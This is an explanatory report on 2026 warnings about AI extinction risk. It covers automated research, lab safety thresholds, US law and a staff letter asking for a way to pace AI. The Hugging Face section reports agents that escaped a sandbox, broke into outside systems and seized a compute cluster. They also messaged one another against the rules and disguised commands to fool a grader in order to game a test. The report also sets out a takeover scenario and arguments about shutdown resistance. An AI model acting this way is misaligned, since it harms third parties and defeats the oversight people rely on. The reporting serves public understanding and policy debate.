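# AI researchers' calls for regulation over extinction risk in 2026

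## What the researchers feared and where US law stood

Between June and December 2026, people who build advanced artificial intelligence in the United States warned publicly that it might escape human control and kill everyone, and they asked governments for the means to slow their own work. On June 4 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Over the summer, AI agents at its competitor OpenAI escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late July, staff of several rival firms signed a joint letter supporting an international effort to make a slowdown possible. The warnings reached a mass audience in September, when an Anthropic researcher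 resigned with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The post received over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Members of Congress introduced bills to require kill switches, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and to set up a federal regulator. The White House reached an agreement with six companies and in October announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

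### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but was far behind the best models by 2026. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs have outplayed every human for two decades but can do nothing else, whereas a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion at once.

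Misalignment is a difference between a system's goals or behaviour and what its developers intended. For example, a coding agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test. That is mostly harmless, but the researchers worry about misalignment in systems that can do far more damage.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI model designs its successor, writes the training code and runs the experiments. The successor then does the same job better, so each generation may take less time to build than the last. Anthropic's researchers wrote in June that AI had not yet reached this stage but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", Fortune (2026) reported.

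An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed a tenth of all people would also be a catastrophe, but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. The definition includes permanent loss of control, which matters for AI because machines could take control and leave people alive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by a large group of experts, uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even when regaining control is impossible, in some cases humanity would survive, permanently on the margins.

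### The argument for extinction risk

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems may come to do AI research themselves.
2. Their capability may then grow faster than people's understanding of them.
3. The goals they acquire in training may not be the ones their developers intended.
4. People could not correct a system with the wrong goals once it was more capable than they are.

The claim about AI research has the most direct evidence behind it. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. But research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, which this figure does not measure. Critics doubted the company's forecast, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

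The fear that AI's capabilities would outrun researchers' understanding of them is mostly about speed. Researchers have two years to study the current generation of models if the next takes two years to arrive, but only a month if it takes a month. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, goes much further and predicts that AI will compress innovation from months to seconds, with models rewriting themselves into forms that no human can read. A timescale of seconds is hard to believe, because training a frontier model ties up an enormous data centre, and even a cleverer designer would have to wait for the machines. But capabilities would still outrun understanding at a slower pace, as long as developing the next model took less time than studying the current one.

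The worry about goals comes from how developers make these systems. Developers adjust a vast number of numerical parameters until the outputs score well, rather than writing a model's aims in code. Good scores are compatible with more than one aim, since a model might learn to do what its graders want or to get good grades. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that, without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of building advanced AI would probably end in loss of control for this sort of reason. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) presents her argument alongside several later ones. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and his colleagues stress self-preservation. A system can pursue almost any aim better if it stays switched on, so it could come to resist shutdown without anyone having trained it to.

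Attempts to correct a misaligned system might also fail because it could evade control. Bengio's group lists deception, programming and long-term planning among the abilities that would help it do so. The physicist Anthony Aguirre attributes the danger to a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. If he is right, developers could make a very capable system much safer by leaving out one of the three.

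Experts disagree widely on how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the disagreement to differing views about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. The most disputed premises are therefore those about goals and correction, which depend on systems that do not exist yet. The premise about goals is probably harder to settle by experiment, since a model that shares its developers' aims can look the same in a test as one that hides different aims. Deployment deserves more attention than it gets, because a misaligned model without access to money, networks or other machines would have few means of causing harm.

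Small disagreements about each premise can produce large disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 13% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). At 80% each the answer is 41%, and at 30% each it is under 1%. These are chances of losing control of AI, and extinction would require a further step. The odds that well-known figures have given in public also cover different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Such numbers are judgements rather than measurements, and Axios notes that inside a lab they can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

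### Two warnings in 2023

These concerns predate 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers, including Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one. No leading lab announced a pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war and called for making its reduction a global priority. The heads of the leading labs signed this one: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recalls. It was easier to sign because it did not commit them to any specific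 action.

### Federal policy up to June 2026

In mid-2026 no federal statute imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models. The law firm Brooks Pierce wrote in *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (June 9, 2026) that the country still had no comprehensive federal law on developing or deploying AI. Another firm, Davis Polk, found no federal standard for reporting safety incidents either. President Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration aimed to beat China in AI and treated regulation mainly as an obstacle.

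The remaining oversight was voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on May 5, 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government staff test models before release, often in versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

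The administration's attitude shifted somewhat in April, after Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. The White House considered requiring a government review before release. In late May it abruptly postponed signing a draft order, and on June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical one, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on classified tests of their hacking ability and not on whether they might escape their developers' control. The order states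 that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported that night. The department relaxed the controls after about two weeks. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute, public criteria or court review. It accepts that the move against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the secrecy and the government's discretion. That objection seems right, because by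 the end of June Washington had shown that it could take a frontier model off the market, and no public rule set out when it would do so.

### State laws and the fight over preemption

Three states had gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user, which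 is what the researchers feared.

New York's RAISE Act, in its final form of March 2026, closely follows California's, and so does Illinois's SB 315, which legislators sent to the governor on June 26. The main differences, drawn from Davis Polk and from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
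| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three are mainly disclosure laws. A developer sets its own risk thresholds, and the state can punish it for breaking its commitments or hiding an incident. None of them limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build the next one. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omitted this requirement.

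Even these laws were under threat of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband money to the states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Frontier risks were not a major focus of that proposal, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

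Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that AI is plainly interstate commerce. Opponents answer that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Raw Story for *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* that preemption makes sense "but only if you've got strong guardrails". The complaint about differing state rules is weak for frontier models, because the three state laws share their thresholds and most of their definitions, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

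In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft House bill that would establish federal rules on transparency and incident reporting in exchange for a three-year ban on state regulation of model development. The draft met immediate resistance. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, had denounced any preemption of the states, and that even Anthropic wanted preemption "construed narrowly".

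### Congress before the summer, and its calendar

Some lawmakers were uneasy well before the companies' staff spoke up. On April 16, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reprinted by Representative Dave Min's office, describes a discussion of deepfake pornography, federal workers' use of chatbots and AI's energy use. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he also wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put guardrails in place.

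He had some grounds for this in how Congress passes laws. A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and the chamber's officers refer it to a committee, where most bills stop. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, and then the other chamber must pass identical text. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. The president can sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Sponsors in a hurry often try to attach their text to a large bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

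Pending bills also face a deadline. Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it in the new Congress and start over in committee. Voters elected the new Congress on November 3, 2026, but the old members, including those who lost or are retiring, keep their seats until January. They continue to meet after the election in what is called the lame-duck session. Party leaders use it to clear unfinished business, and departing members can vote without facing voters again. In early December 2026, about four weeks of the session remained.

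## What raised the alarm in June and July 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research its own models were doing. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. These disclosures were the main evidence behind the warnings of the following months. Anthropic's figures are relevant to the premise about automated research, and the break-in is relevant to the premises about goals and correction.

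### Anthropic's figures on automated research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, starts with results from public tests. METR, an independent research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. The length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

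Most of the new evidence came from inside Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores quality. In March, it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

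Other tests measured how well AI models do research. Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

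In another experiment, agents running on Claude worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

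Claude is weakest at deciding what to work on. To measure this, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the models' answers with what the researcher did. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This sample favours the models because it consists of human mistakes. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time, which is the clearest evidence in the publication that human judgement still adds a good deal.

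Anthropic concluded that AI development is probably heading toward AI doing most of the work while people set the direction and judge the results. It could not rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which rare misalignment in today's models might compound as they build their successors. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the piece, had made a bolder forecast in May, putting the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

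Anthropic's request was milder than some of the coverage suggested. The headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as urging a global pause. According to the article's text, it would be good for the world "to have the option" of slowing or pausing, and Anthropic would expect to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

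### Targets and thresholds

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Harvey 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, that it had reached the intern goal and was aiming for the researcher by March 2028. It uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

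OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

The companies' safety policies set different thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have helped each OpenAI researcher in 2024, which calls for tighter security. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate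 safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, sets its threshold at either of two points:

- Claude could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research.

Doubling the pace is harder than it sounds because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, extra computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year. At double the pace, a year would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total.

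Crossing this line does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic now argues in its policy that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires safeguards against misuse and misalignment before a model with dangerous research abilities goes into public or high-risk internal use, but not before the company develops it further.

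A doubling of the pace would therefore cross Anthropic's line, while OpenAI could still be well short of Critical. Yet only OpenAI's policy requires a complete halt, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has reached Critical. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. This is a serious weakness because the company would be deciding whether to stop its own most valuable work.

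### An illustration: how fast could the generations come?

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company takes 12 months to build a generation of models, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the next takes 6 months, then 3, then 1.5. The sum 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... never exceeds 24, so any number of generations would arrive within 24 months of the start.

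Suppose each generation is also twice as hard to build. Twice the work at twice the speed takes the same time, so every generation still takes 12 months. In general, each generation takes as long as the previous one, multiplied by the growth in difficulty and divided by the growth in speed. If difficulty grows by half while speed doubles, each generation takes three quarters as long as the last, and the total is 48 months instead of 24. If difficulty triples while speed doubles, each generation takes longer than the last.

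In an intermediate case, perhaps 3 of the original 12 months go to something that better software can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish, so only the other 9 months shrink.

| Generation | Research speed doubles | Speed and difficulty both double | Speed doubles, but 3 months are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 5.3 |
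| 4 | 1.5 | 12 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Total for all five | about 23 | 60 | about 32 |

METR's measurements are evidence against the steady 12 months. The length of tasks models can handle now doubles in four months instead of seven, so progress on this measure is about 1.75 times as fast. But this measures what models can do and does not isolate AI's effect on the speed of research. Companies have also been buying more computing power. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025, and OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly.

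The evidence for endless halving is weaker still. If researchers really produced four times as much with AI, and models improved only 1.75 times as fast, then most of the extra effort went into harder problems or was held up by bottlenecks. This comparison is rough because the figures measure different things over different periods. Both companies describe bottlenecks. At Anthropic, engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI expects that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear, and that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than the amount of code it writes and the number of experiments it runs.

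The case with the fixed months is probably closest to the truth. In that case, there can't be infinitely many generations in two years, but a new generation every three or four months would still leave little time for safety research.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and informed law enforcement, but did not know whose AI was responsible.

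Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. The day before this disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

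OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives a fuller account and shows that the company had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, both against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand how much this mattered. Staff repaired the damage and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents were back online, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

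Hugging Face was the worst-affected outside company. The agents also took over part of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other online services. Inside OpenAI, they gained full control of a research computing cluster. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

OpenAI blames the agents' break-in on reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score, and on a failure to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93% were among these 198. Most agents had already found the answers by cheating, but they carried on because they believed the grading program would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some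 agents refused to join in, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. On August 18, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which set out stricter isolation for its research systems and much wider automatic monitoring. Staff must pause any activity that triggers the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

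Slowing research down can be hard even inside one company, as another restriction at OpenAI showed. On August 7 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in, might have Critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure systems. In the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

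Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took the pause as a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, to her, pacing means labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. The article added that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time.

### How outside experts read the incident

The first dispute was about OpenAI's own rules, which also require a halt if a model reaches a Critical level of hacking ability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that either the models had crossed this threshold or OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) also reported doubt that they had crossed it, because the threshold might require a more severe class of vulnerability. The wording allows both views, since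 it requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or new strategies against hardened targets, and it is debatable whether Hugging Face is a hardened target.

The most alarmed reading came from Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra recounts that she had expected a few stray agents, but the team found about 1,200 that were meant to be working separately, 700 of which had cooperated in the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised their commands to fool the automatic grader, but a human reviewer would have been reading the same records.

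Cotra felt that this was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then disable the systems meant to catch them and recruit newer models, until they controlled the company's research. Governments and armies might by then depend on the company's AI. The 50% figure is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. Her forecast about hidden operations is more useful, because it concerns a specific ability and can be checked around the end of February 2027.

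Security specialists could find the case more familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws old lessons from it, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code and watching credentials closely. On this view, only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. OpenAI had also told the models to hack things and had turned off its usual safeguards. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this may overstate how well they work, because OpenAI had improved them with hindsight during its investigation.

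The deflationary reading explains how the agents got out better than why they tried. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and some had noted in their reasoning that doing so was probably unauthorised. The forbidden messages had also begun in training runs in May, before the July tests, and became more common as training went on. METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

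The agents escaped containment and acted in ways OpenAI did not intend, which makes the premise about unintended goals more believable, but the incident is not evidence that AI will cause extinction. The agents were pursuing a test score, and Cotra herself observes that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term. OpenAI took worryingly long to notice, but once it did, it could still stop the runs and lock the model away, which is the kind of control that the kill switch bills in Congress are meant to guarantee.

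Automated research would make such a delay more dangerous, because misaligned agents could help train their successors before anyone caught them. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, called it "insane" to hand over control of self-improvement to a system that is not clearly aligned. Nolan (2026) interviewed him for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* about a letter that staff of the rival companies had published on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

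## The Pacing the Frontier letter

The staff's letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is two short paragraphs long and contains one request to the US government. Its signatories wanted the means to slow AI development later if necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down in July 2026. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

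### The text

The signatories begin by writing that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this outcome is not guaranteed. They then write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating research. Nobody can predict exactly how much this will speed up progress, they say, but there is "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will grow faster than people can understand or control. This covers a good part of the argument for extinction risk, but the signatories never mention extinction or describe what an uncontrolled system might do. They also attribute the belief about automation to the companies, so someone who doubted that automation was close could still sign.

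In the letter's second paragraph, the signatories write that industry, governments and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that did so could lose customers and researchers to its rivals, who would keep advancing the frontier. All of them might therefore keep racing even if all would prefer to go slower, which is why Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. The signatories add that the world has no tools for coordinating a slowdown across the whole frontier.

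The signatories want the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development at the frontier. They give no examples of these tools, but technical tools might let countries check what their rivals are training, and governance tools might establish who decides to slow down and when. The Center for American Progress noted that the signatories had left the mechanisms undefined. One signatory, the Meta engineer Lauren Deason, also wanted "much more clarity" about what the ability to pace AI would mean.

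Some coverage turned this into a demand for an immediate slowdown. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report from CNN's news service, opens by claiming that staff had urged the government to slow AI down so that safety measures could catch up. But Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The March 2023 open letter, by contrast, had called for an immediate halt.

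### Who signed and who did not

Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann signed the letter. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, added his name within days, as did Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

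The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, 1,224 a day later and 1,293 on the morning of July 30. *Open letters about AI development*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gives the latest exact count, 1,324 on August 2. Most signatories had evidently signed before the letter came out. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* mentions that Bloomberg had already reported that the letter was circulating.

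The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the launch list. It has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, who make up nearly a quarter of the total. The signatories include 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 are from smaller labs, such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, with a few from companies including Microsoft and Amazon.

Amodei was the only head of a big AI company among the leading names. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis were not among them, although Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed a standards body for testing frontier models. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, as the only lab conspicuously missing. Musk had signed the 2023 letter,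 which asked for far more.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies after its publication. OpenAI said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic linked its support to its June research on self-improvement. The endorsements committed the companies to little, since neither promised to slow down or specified when it would want others to. Altman wanted the government to control both the tools and the decision to use them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

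Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta declined to comment on the letter, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN.

### What share of the staff signed

On the evening of July 28, the researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the letter's web page for each company's name and divided the number of signatures by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures, which appear in the table beside akrolsmir's counts from the same day.

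| Company | Signatures in the saved launch list | Signatures counted by Trask | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,054 | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The signature counts look sound. Searching for a company's name could count some people twice, for instance if their job title repeated it, but Trask's numbers are only slightly higher than the earlier ones, and people were still signing.

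The staff numbers are less reliable. They rely on LinkedIn profiles, which can include people who have left a company and omit staff who never joined the site. The figure for Google is the most doubtful. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so this number presumably covers only DeepMind, but the signatories include staff from other parts of Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. If that is right, the true share at DeepMind was below 1.9%, and the share across all of Google was far below 1.9%.

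Even exact figures for the share of staff who signed would reveal little about what the rest thought. Some had probably never seen the letter, and others may have agreed with it but worried about their jobs. If 350 of a company's 10,000 staff signed, they would be 3.5% of those who could have signed if everyone saw the letter, but 35% if only 1,000 people saw it. Trask's method can't distinguish between these cases. Some of those who did not sign certainly disagreed with the letter. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes that accusations of virtue signalling came from inside the industry, including from Google DeepMind.

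The gap between the companies is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's share was about five times Google's, but Anthropic's chief executive had signed and the company had called in June for a way to pause, so its employees took less of a risk by signing. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI.

These shares do not show that most AI company staff want the option of a slowdown. Even if all 1,324 signatories had worked for these three companies, they would have made up only 5% of the staff. But the concern clearly extended beyond a few safety researchers. Mowshowitz observes that "a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed", and the people in charge of research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are better placed than most of their colleagues to know how close automated research is.

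### Their reasons

Signatories could add personal comments, and 70 had done so at launch. Others explained their views on social media. The signatories agreed on the request but disagreed about how dangerous AI already was and whether a slowdown would be a good idea.

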